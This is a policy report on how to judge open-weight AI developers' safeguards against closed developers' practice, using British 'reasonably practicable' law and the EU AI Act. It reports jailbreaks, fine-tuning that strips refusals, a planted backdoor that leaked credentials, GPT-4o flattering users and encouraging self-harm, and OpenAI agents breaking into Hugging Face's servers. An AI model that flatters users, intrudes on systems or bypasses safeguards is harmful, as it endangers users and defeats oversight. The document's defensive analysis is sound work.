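# Benchmarking open-weight AI developers against closed developers' safeguards

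## What is being compared, and by what standard

Companies release large AI models in two main ways. Some keep the model on computers they control and let people use it through an app or a programming interface (an API). Others publish the model as files that anyone can download and run. The choice affects safety because the most capable models may give real help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025, after testing could not rule out that those models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

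Many such safeguards work only while the developer runs the model, which makes it hard to hold all developers to one standard. For example, two developers might have models of about equal capability. One offers its model through an API, screens requests and answers with classifiers (smaller models that flag dangerous content), bans abusive accounts and guards the model files against theft. The other has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests and has put the files on a public website. The second developer cannot run classifiers on other people's computers, and it has no reason to guard files against theft when anyone can download them.

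An assessor comparing an open-weight developer with a closed one needs a clear account of what each has released and a standard for judging the difference. Marking the open-weight developer down for every missing safeguard would fail it before the assessor had looked at the model, but excusing every missing safeguard would let a developer avoid a safeguard by making it impossible.

### Open weights, closed models and open source

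A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until the model behaves as its developer wants. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the product of a very resource-intensive process, and anyone who holds them can train the model further for their own purposes at small cost. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its training data and code are public. A closed model's weights stay with the developer or hosts it has chosen.

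"Open source" is a stronger claim than "open weight", and people often use the term loosely. In science and software, it means that others can inspect the code, data and methods and rebuild the work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. This is a serious gap for research but hardly matters for misuse, since a person who wants to strip out a model's refusals needs the weights but not the original data. Licences do little to prevent misuse either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly forbade it.

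Open-weight developers often also run a hosted service, meaning an app or API on their own or contracted servers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government bodies that test AI models. While the weights were unpublished, Moonshot could have used any safeguard available to a closed developer. "Open" and "closed" therefore describe a release at a given time more accurately than they describe a company.

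### A standard borrowed from safety law

Closed developers' practice can serve as a benchmark only if there is a standard for how much of it others must match, and at what cost. British health and safety law has dealt with this problem for decades in mines, factories and chemical plants. It requires those who create risks at work, known as duty-holders, to reduce them so far as is "reasonably practicable". Risk specialists say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for its own staff, treats the two phrases as essentially equivalent.

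Applying this test to AI models is a proposal. HSE wrote its guidance for workplace risks, and failing the test does not in itself mean a developer has broken any rule about AI. The test offers a disciplined way to argue about safeguards that differ in kind.

The core of the "reasonably practicable" standard comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a mine. HSE explains that the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to make the roof and sides of an underground road secure. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

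This standard is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which allows a firm to refuse a safety measure when its cost, *C*, exceeds the value of the risk it removes, *B*. Under gross disproportion, the firm may refuse only when *C* > *k* × *B*, where *k* is greater than 1. A measure that costs £3 million and prevents £2 million of expected harm fails the ordinary test, yet the law may still require it. HSE sets no single value for *k* and says the decision takes judgement, but it also says that the larger the risk, the greater the disproportion a duty-holder may have to bear. Its examples are extreme cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is plainly too much, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly proportionate. Catastrophic misuse of AI is closer in scale to the explosion, though estimates of its probability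 are much less reliable than those for a chemical plant.

Some critics question *Edwards* as an authority. The trade magazine SHP notes that it was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal prosecution, and that it predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which HSE enforces. These objections might help a factory owner's legal defence, but they matter less for AI, where the test has no legal force and should be used only if it is sensible.

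In practice inspectors usually compare what a duty-holder does with relevant good practice, rather than weighing risks against costs. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines relevant good practice as standards of risk control that HSE has judged and recognised as satisfying the law when a duty-holder applies them appropriately to the case. The sources include approved codes, technical standards and guidance from trade bodies. An unwritten practice can also qualify if it is well defined and a sector has adopted it. HSE expects duty-holders to meet relevant good practice as a minimum.

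Duty-holders may depart from it only if they satisfy HSE that the alternative is ["at least as effective"](HSE) in controlling the risk.

That condition makes the standard usable for open-weight developers because it allows a functional equivalent, meaning a different measure that reduces the same risk by about as much. A developer without a classifier therefore doesn't fail the standard for that reason alone, but it may fail if it also has no equivalent.

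New technology often has no settled good practice, so HSE expects duty-holders to follow whatever good practice exists and then ask whether they can do more, on the presumption that they will. Where a single event could harm large numbers of people, meeting good practice may not be enough. In such cases HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments about the probability of failure, so a developer who argues mainly that misuse is unlikely would start at a disadvantage.

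The analogy is weakest when someone has to decide what counts as good practice. HSE decides this after discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others, but AI has no settled equivalent. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted industry standard for deciding when a developer should publish weights. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but describe most risk management as voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are starting to make some practices legal duties. An assessor of AI developers must therefore do part of the regulator's job and explain why a given safeguard counts as good practice.

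HSE accepts that an old plant may not be able to meet every modern standard and looks for partial upgrades instead, but an open-weight developer cannot upgrade copies of a model that other people already have. The fair time to apply the test is therefore before release, when the developer is in the position of someone designing a new plant.

### The leading developer or the industry median

The choice of benchmark can decide the result. Suppose ten developers have models of similar capability. Two screen both requests and answers for dangerous biology, five screen only requests, and three screen nothing. Eight of the ten fall short if the benchmark is the leaders' practice, but only three do if it is the median. To meet the median, an open-weight developer needs only a safeguard equivalent to screening requests.

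HSE considers it a fallacy that a high standard becomes compulsory once a few employers have adopted it. Firms exceed good practice for many reasons, including reputation and agreements with their staff, and they may later relax to the accepted level. This is a reason not to treat the most cautious AI company's whole programme as the minimum for everyone. But the median is no better as a standard, since it measures what firms do and not whether that is adequate. Özcan and colleagues describe very uneven practice: Meta released its most advanced open-weight models of early 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and Mistral, a French developer, had published little beyond a framework for moderating inputs. Adding careless developers to the group lowers the median, and if the group includes enough open-weight developers, having no server-side safeguards becomes the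 norm.

A more defensible course is to treat recognised good practice as the minimum and the leaders' extra measures as candidates for adoption. If a leader already uses a measure, it is technically possible and at least one company can afford it. The developer under assessment then has to match the measure's effect or show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate. For catastrophic risks, this will often put the benchmark closer to the leader's safeguards than to the median developer's, but the assessor has to justify each measure separately.

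### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The comparison also needs models of similar capability. The best open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, so the natural comparison for a new open-weight model is often an earlier closed model and the safeguards its developer used for it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. It compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and counted back to the latest date when the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. When Epoch required a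 strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyber capability alone, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on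 fewer tests, and says its test set-up probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly.

Later figures fall in much the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so this does not show that the gap widened after July. The newest general figures are a researcher's own calculations from a public index of model scores (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. For the leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, the gap was 177 days.

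All these numbers measure what models can do, not what a malicious user can get from them. When UK AISI / CAISI tested Kimi K3, they ran the closed American models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have. The closed models were well ahead. The strongest achieved the most severe kind of software exploit on 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and a weaker model that complies may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses. The lag helps an assessor choose a comparator and is relevant to marginal risk (what a release adds to the help already available), but it does not measure the danger of a release.

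Some companies have released both open-weight and closed models, which allows a comparison within one developer. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and released GPT-5 through its API two days later. Google DeepMind publishes the weights of its Gemma models and keeps its Gemini models closed. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, then released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights. Within one company, resources and attitude to risk are roughly constant, so a difference in safeguards is more likely to come from the form of release. The comparison still needs an adjustment for capability, because a less capable model may need less protection. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at about 141 and GPT-5 at 150, a wider gap than the eight points that separated the best open-weight and closed models on average in early 2026.

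After choosing a comparator and a standard, the assessor has three questions to answer. Which of the closed developer's safeguards can an open-weight developer also use, so that the two can be fairly compared directly? Where it cannot use a safeguard, does another measure reduce the same risk by about as much? If the substitutes fall short, is publishing the weights itself below good practice, even considering the benefits of open release?

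## Which safeguards survive the publication of weights

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described in detail the safeguards for its new model, Claude Opus 4. The report is a useful inventory because it covers both the limits on how people use the model and the protection of the weights. Anthropic's policy requires these "ASL-3" measures once a model can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached that point, but adopted the measures as a precaution because it could no longer rule out the possibility.

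In a 2026 review of that policy, Anthropic wrote that it had been improving the safeguards since then and that some other companies had introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons. Their use by several companies strengthens the case for counting these classifiers as good practice.

Publishing the weights affects safeguards like these in five different ways.

| What happens on release | Safeguards | Who can apply them afterwards |
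|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | Capability evaluations, governance, documentation, a channel for incident reports | The developer, and outside testers too |
| Applies only until release | Weight security | Nobody, since the files are public |
| Survives but can be undone | Refusal training | Anyone with a copy can keep it or remove it |
| Ends except on the developer's hosted service | Input and output classifiers, usage monitoring, identity checks, account bans, patching and rollback | The developer, on its own service only |
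| Passes to whoever runs the copy | Filters, access limits, logging, updates, checks that the files are genuine | Each host or user who chooses to |

A measure can fall into two of these groups. Once the weights are published, for example, the developer cannot enforce its classifiers on copies that others run, but a business that runs a copy can install its own.

### Evaluations, governance and incident reports

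In a capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks that stand in for stages of weapons development or a cyberattack, and the developer compares the results with a threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some of Anthropic's outside red-teamers (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) reported that Opus 4's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested.

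An open-weight developer can run the same tests as a closed one. It can also have a written policy that ties protections to capability, hire auditors and publish its findings. The assessor can compare two developers directly on all of these, with no allowance for how they release their models. A developer that publishes a highly capable model without testing it for dangerous capabilities has skipped a safeguard it could have applied.

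The same test result may call for different decisions about open-weight and closed models, though. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts an existing set of risk protocols by identifying those that rely on the developer's power to restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. It concludes that open-weight developers should set their capability triggers more conservatively, because restricted access and built-in safeguards prevent some of the harm a closed model could cause, and a published model has much less of this protection. If two developers' models got the same score on a virology test, the closed developer could reasonably release its model behind classifiers while the open-weight developer held back. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework with Z.ai, which develops the open-weight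 GLM models. Z.ai has therefore endorsed the stricter triggers, although this does not show that it applies them to its own releases.

Incident reporting survives only in part. Any developer can receive reports, investigate them and notify the authorities. A closed developer can also find misuse in its own records, but Tse and colleagues point out that an open-weight developer cannot watch deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a case to its source. A low incident count is therefore weak evidence about an open-weight model's safety, because the developer may not be hearing about misuse.

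Publication also lets outsiders whom the developer did not choose check its claims and attack the model with the same tools an adversary would use. Some interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) needs direct access to the weights, which an API alone does not give. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. The developer can use such findings in its next model, and an assessor should credit this gain in oversight.

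### Weight security

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it on other machines, beyond the reach of the developer's monitoring and classifiers. Anthropic gives this as its reason for guarding the weights, so weight security largely serves to protect the other safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and insiders without access to the systems that handle the weights. It does not cover states that target the company specifically, or insiders who have that access.

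The measures belong to a set of more than 100 new controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a low limit makes theft slow. At one megabyte a second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to copy, which gives security staff time to notice and cut the connection. Anthropic called its own version of this limit preliminary. Under another control, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. Company computers block software that is not on an approved list. At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related roles.

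Controls against theft of the weights have nothing left to protect once the weights are public, but before publication they are as useful to an open-weight developer as to a closed one. A thief might take an early version with no refusal training, or take the model before the developer has finished the tests it will use to decide whether to publish at all, which would pre-empt that decision. An assessor can therefore reasonably hold an open-weight developer to closed developers' practice until it has decided whether to publish. When a developer has finished its tests and will publish in two weeks, theft would expose the public at most two weeks earlier, and the cost of an elaborate security programme could well be grossly disproportionate.

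Marking weight security "not applicable" for an open-weight developer would be a mistake. Closed developers secure their weights because they think a capable model is dangerous in the hands of people they cannot monitor. Publishing the weights deliberately gives such people the model, so the assessor still has to look for another safeguard that serves the same purpose.

### Classifiers, monitoring and bans

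The classifiers that guard Opus 4 are language models that read requests and replies in real time and block a narrow range of harmful content. At first they blocked only content related to biological weapons. To build them, Anthropic sorted uses of its models into those it prohibits, those that may be legitimate but relate to the threat, and those that are clearly fine. It then generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers to tell them apart.

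Anthropic designed the classifiers to block help with long processes rather than to hide single facts, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. The experts it consulted thought that most of the danger lay in these processes, where a novice would need to return to the model repeatedly. The company therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past both the model's refusals and the classifiers. In a companion report on these safeguards, Anthropic says it worries most about jailbreaks that produce detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. The classifiers need some extra computing power and block some legitimate requests by mistake.

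Other measures work more slowly. Offline monitoring examines conversations after they happen, so it can use more powerful classifiers than a live system but cannot interrupt a conversation. Identity checks let established organisations apply for exemptions from some of the classifiers. Anthropic reviews each organisation's legitimacy, security and past compliance, and continues to monitor it afterwards. Anthropic can also ban abusers once it has found them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

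All of these measures depend on requests passing through the developer's computers. A developer can publish a classifier alongside its weights, which helps businesses that want one, but Casper and colleagues consider such a filter trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Someone running a downloaded copy has no account with the developer, so the developer cannot check their identity or ban them.

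On its own hosted service, an open-weight developer can use every safeguard Anthropic uses, and the assessor can hold it to the same standard there. How far this protects the public depends on how many would-be misusers could run the model elsewhere. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune (train further on new data), so the risk from frontier models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This argument is more persuasive about running a model than about removing its safeguards because, as they also note, one skilled person can remove them and share the result with many others. The hosted service and the published copy need separate scores, because a determined misuser can choose whichever is less protected.

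### Refusal training

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers, and further training steers it towards those rated highly. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them. The resulting behaviour is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too.

Anyone who can train an open-weight model further can also remove the safeguards trained into it. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have versions fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and they think a user with enough data and effort can undo the safeguards in any model. According to CBS News, a search for "abliterated", the usual label for models with their refusals removed, returns more than 8,000 results on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The count may include many variants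 of the same model and does not measure harmful use, but it shows that a person who wants such a model seldom has to make one. Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals.

Some open-weight models' safeguards fail even when the weights are unchanged. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, took a week to get Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to explain how to make explosives and chemical weapons, using only the instructions given to the model. Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot and heard nothing back. Mindgard has a commercial interest in such findings, and Kimi's failure to refuse does not show that the methods it described would have worked.

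Refusal training still has some value after release. It applies to everyone who uses the model as published, including customers of hosting services that don't modify it, and it may deter people who are only curious. It offers little protection against a determined misuser. The ASL-3 standard in Anthropic's policy requires the company to show, by red-teaming, that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently obtain information that makes them far more dangerous than other available tools would. A footnote to this requirement says that passing may be ["difficult or impossible"](S3) once weights are public, because fine-tuning removes safeguards so easily.

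Anthropic competes with open-weight developers, so its view of their prospects may be biased, but Casper and colleagues, several of whom work in academic or government laboratories, reach much the same conclusion about fine-tuning. Taken literally, the requirement allows an open-weight developer to pass only if its model lacks the dangerous knowledge, for instance because the developer filtered the training data, or if other tools already provide as much help as the model does.

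### Controls that pass to whoever runs the copy

In October 2026 Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA published joint guidance for businesses that run open-weight models themselves. Scovetta (2026) announced it on Microsoft's behalf in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias) and divides these into 30 narrower types. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes the companies' central point that safeguards run by the provider ["are no longer universally enforceable"](S5) when others hold the weights. A business that downloads a model may have to supply the controls that a closed provider would have supplied.

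Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend several layers of safeguards that a business can change quickly: filters on requests, moderation of replies, limits on who can use the system and how often, and human oversight. An operator can update a filter without changing the model, while retraining a model and distributing new weights may take too long to keep up with new threats.

They also advise businesses to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. The developer signs the files cryptographically, and the business checks the signature to confirm that the files are exactly as published. If a model arrives unsigned, the business should record its integrity as an open risk. Testing can't replace this check because it may miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery planted one in a small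 Alibaba model using a public dataset and a rented processor. When the altered model met its trigger inside a coding tool, it handed over the project's credentials. Checking the signature exposes changes made after signing, but not a backdoor that the original developer put in. Open-weight developers can keep using signatures after release because they protect the files from alteration without requiring the weights to be secret.

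Tools for operators are becoming easier to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that on 1 December 2026 NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools for testing models and training them to reduce the weaknesses found. NVIDIA and Microsoft's list of risks is also part of a public index that compares open-weight and closed models on whether they refuse harmful requests and still answer legitimate ones.

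Passing a safeguard to the operator works against catastrophic misuse only where the operator and the potential misuser are different people. A bank that runs an open-weight model can stop its customers and staff from misusing it, but a person who downloads the same model in order to misuse it will leave the same controls off. An open-weight developer can earn credit for helping cloud companies, employers and others who serve a model to the public by providing signed files, ready-made filters and clear documentation. But the person running a private copy may be the misuser, so "the deployer is responsible" is not a complete answer.

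### Why a release cannot be recalled

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluations found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. A few months later OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which has been downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked hosts to remove the old one. That would have made the faulty model harder to find, but it would not have changed the copies people already had.

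Publishing a model's weights also limits the developer's ability to correct it later. When a closed developer fixes a model, everyone who uses its service gets the fix. Tse and colleagues note that an update to an open-weight model works only if the people running it adopt it, and a misuser has good reason to keep the old version.

The harm from a failed safeguard is roughly *r* × *T*, where *r* is the rate of harmful use and *T* is the time before the developer closes the gap. For a closed model, *T* is the time taken to discover the failure plus the time taken to fix it. A jailbreak that goes unnoticed for 20 days and takes 10 more to fix leaves the model exposed for 30 days. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot close the gap, so the harm stops growing only if *r* falls. This may happen, for example, as software companies repair the flaws that a model has learned to exploit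 and attackers move on to better models. Help with a biological weapon could stay dangerous for much longer, since better models do not make old instructions less useful.

Withdrawing a closed model does not undo what users have already learned from it, but it prevents further use and lets the developer learn from mistakes. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 measures, it wrote that they would almost certainly not be perfect and that it hoped to improve them quickly. An open-weight developer cannot plan to improve the safeguards on copies it has given away. It can delay publication but not reverse it, so it needs more confidence before release than a closed developer does.

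### How well closed safeguards hold

None of this would matter much if closed developers' safeguards did not work. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes every current technique as flawed and explains why developers combine several. Suppose refusal training, a classifier on requests and a classifier on replies each miss one dangerous request in ten. If they fail independently, one request in a thousand gets past all three. That estimate does not hold for a universal jailbreak, because a single method gets past every layer and the failures are no longer independent.

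Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' defences about half the time, although the rate had been falling. These figures are for prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs written to circumvent its safeguards, and they cover many kinds of bad behaviour. They are weaker evidence about the specialised classifiers that guard against biological weapons.

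*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get each of four leading closed models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was below $300 for two of the models, and $24 for one of those in its weakest subject. The other two resisted every attack FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for them below an estimated $14,000. A better-funded or more inventive attacker might still succeed against them. The results show that the strength of closed safeguards varies greatly, even among the largest developers.

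Closed models' safeguards therefore vary too much to serve as a single benchmark. An open-weight developer compared with one of the two weaker models has to match safeguards that an attacker can bypass for less than $300. Bypassing the safeguards of either of the two stronger models costs at least dozens of times more. With the leaderboard, FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard drawn from peer developers' own defences, which is closer to what an assessor needs than either the best or the worst result.

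Even a weak closed safeguard has an advantage over one that somebody has stripped out of a published model, because the developer can still act after it fails. When FAR.AI tested GPT-5 before its launch, it found the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models, but it still bypassed every safeguard that worked in real time. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI's own account of the work, reports that OpenAI dealt with the flaw before releasing the model. Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks of learning about a jailbreak. It does this partly by having a language model write many variations on the attack and then training a classifier to block them, which works best on attacks that resemble the original. Anthropic can also close the user's account, withdraw an exemption or inform the police.

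A developer can repair only the failures it knows about. It may find them through its own monitoring, by paying people who report jailbreaks, or by watching the forums where people trade them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they are told about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds these flaws and proposes how to handle them. If he and Barton-Cooper are right, closed developers could get more protection from their ability to repair failures than they do now, and an assessor should ask how a developer hears about failures as well as how fast it responds.

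Closed developers' safeguards can also block legitimate users. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use AI in its investigation. CBS News reports that the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. Closed developers address this problem by exempting vetted users, but this helps only organisations that obtained an exemption before the emergency.

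## What current rules ask of developers who publish weights

An assessor can base part of the benchmark on existing law. The European Union's AI Act applies to "general-purpose" models, roughly those that can do many kinds of task well, whether people use them through an API or download them. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that a developer places a model on the EU market when it first uploads the files to a public repository. The developer then counts as the model's provider and has the legal duties, even if another company runs the repository. A developer outside the EU can also become a provider when someone else builds its model into a product sold there, unless the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU.

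### The exemption for open-source models

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) finds exemptions for open source in four articles of the Act. Two of these articles exempt open-source providers of general-purpose models from three duties: keeping technical documentation for regulators, giving documentation to businesses that build on the model, and, for companies based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because open weights reveal little about either.

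Many open-weight models don't qualify for the EU's open-source exemption. The European Commission requires a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A research-only licence fails this test, as does one that requires extra permission above a certain number of users. The Commission does allow proportionate terms that forbid uses posing a significant risk to public safety. It also lets developers verify the identity of people who download the model, provided the checks don't discriminate unfairly. A developer can therefore screen downloaders and keep the exemption, but the licence must let those people redistribute the model.

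The exemption ends when a model presents "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that an open licence and a transparent model are not enough to excuse such a provider from its obligations. This fits the purpose of the exemption, because publishing a model makes it easier to inspect, which can partly replace paperwork, but does not make it harder to misuse. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of open-source models with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure the model's safety and security.

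A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model, despite the computing power used to train it, is not among the most advanced. This route may suit open-weight developers, whose models usually lag behind the most advanced ones. A provider cannot contest the classification by citing its safeguards, because under the European Commission's guidelines a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risk after its developer has added protections. A developer that filtered dangerous biology out of the training data could cite the filtering as a way of reducing the risk, but not as grounds for exemption from the rules.

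The guidelines also affect who is responsible for a model after others modify it. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, that means more than 10<sup>25</sup>. Removing refusals takes far less, so the original developer will usually remain the only provider of a model modified in this way. The Commission justifies the threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. The same reasoning suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of small modifications, and the removal of refusals is about as foreseeable as any.

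### How high the Code of Practice sets the standard

The Act describes the duties of systemic-risk providers only in general terms. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted under the direction of independent experts, that gives one detailed way to meet them. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part relevant to catastrophic misuse.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. The Commission expects a company that declines to sign to show by other adequate means that it complies, for instance with a "gap analysis" comparing its own measures with the Code's. An assessor who compares an open-weight developer's measures with the Code's is doing much the same thing.

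One recital of the Code, an introductory passage that guides how to read the commitments, says that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced measure can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code defines "best practice" as what providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best available measures, and "state of the art" as the forefront beyond that. Its standard is therefore much closer to the leading developer's practice than to the median. However, it does not require every developer to copy the leader, because "often" allows exceptions and the glossary says that best practice may sometimes be appropriate.

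Under another recital, signatories agree that an innovation should count as advancing the state of the art if the provider can demonstrate ["equal or superior safety or security outcomes"](S4) by alternative means that are more efficient. An open-weight developer can use this to argue that it doesn't need a classifier if something else achieves the same result. But it has to demonstrate that the result is equal or better, which is about as strict as HSE's test for departing from good practice. The recital does not waive any commitment or make any allowance for cost. The Code ties effort to the size of the risk and has no equivalent of gross disproportion, though it allows simpler compliance for small companies.

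### Safeguards that must withstand fine-tuning

Commitment 5 requires signatories to implement appropriate safety measures throughout a model's life. These measures must be ["sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)"](S4), and signatories must consider how they release and distribute the model.

The rest of the chapter weighs against reading the last part as an excuse for open-weight developers to omit safeguards they cannot run on other people's computers. Its list of things that can create systemic risk includes release strategies and how easily an attacker can remove a model's guardrails. For risk assessment, "model" also includes versions with limited or no safeguards. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to consider the version left after others remove its safeguards. Refusal training alone will rarely be robust enough if that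 version is dangerous, but weak refusals may be sufficient if the model lacks the dangerous capability even after fine-tuning.

The European Commission's chapter gives eight examples of safety measures without making any of them compulsory, so a missing classifier is not in itself a breach. One of them, filtering inputs and outputs, needs a hosted service. Four others are available to an open-weight developer before or at release:

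- filtering the training data
- training the model to refuse
- widening access in stages, including withholding the weights at first
- giving others tools to reduce the risk

The Code treats a delay in publishing the weights as a safeguard, which implies that publishing them later can be acceptable. Its example of data filtering is removing material that might teach a model undesirable behavior, such as giving a false account of its own reasoning. The example does not mention hazardous biology, so a developer that relies on filtering out such material has to make its own case that the filtering works.

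Commitment 4 requires a signatory to determine before release that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin in case people bypass or disable its safeguards. If it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must address them before proceeding. The Code lists restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model among the possible responses. An open-weight developer cannot count on these after release, so its margin has to allow for better attack methods for as long as downloaded copies remain useful. This is the closest the Code comes to forbidding release, but each signatory writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, within limits the Code sets, so two developers could follow the same procedure and reach different conclusions about similar models.

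Open-weight developers have an advantage in outside scrutiny. The Code requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to a model after release, and publishing the weights is one accepted way to do this. The Code also suggests ways of finding misuse that don't need server logs, such as watching public forums and software repositories, offering anonymous reporting channels and paying people who find flaws. An assessor can reasonably ask an open-weight developer to use all of these methods.

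### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code lightens some duties for a model that is no riskier than an earlier one. The earlier model, called a safe reference model, must meet three conditions:

- It either came onto the market before the chapter was published, or has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office.
- The signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards.
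- There is no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

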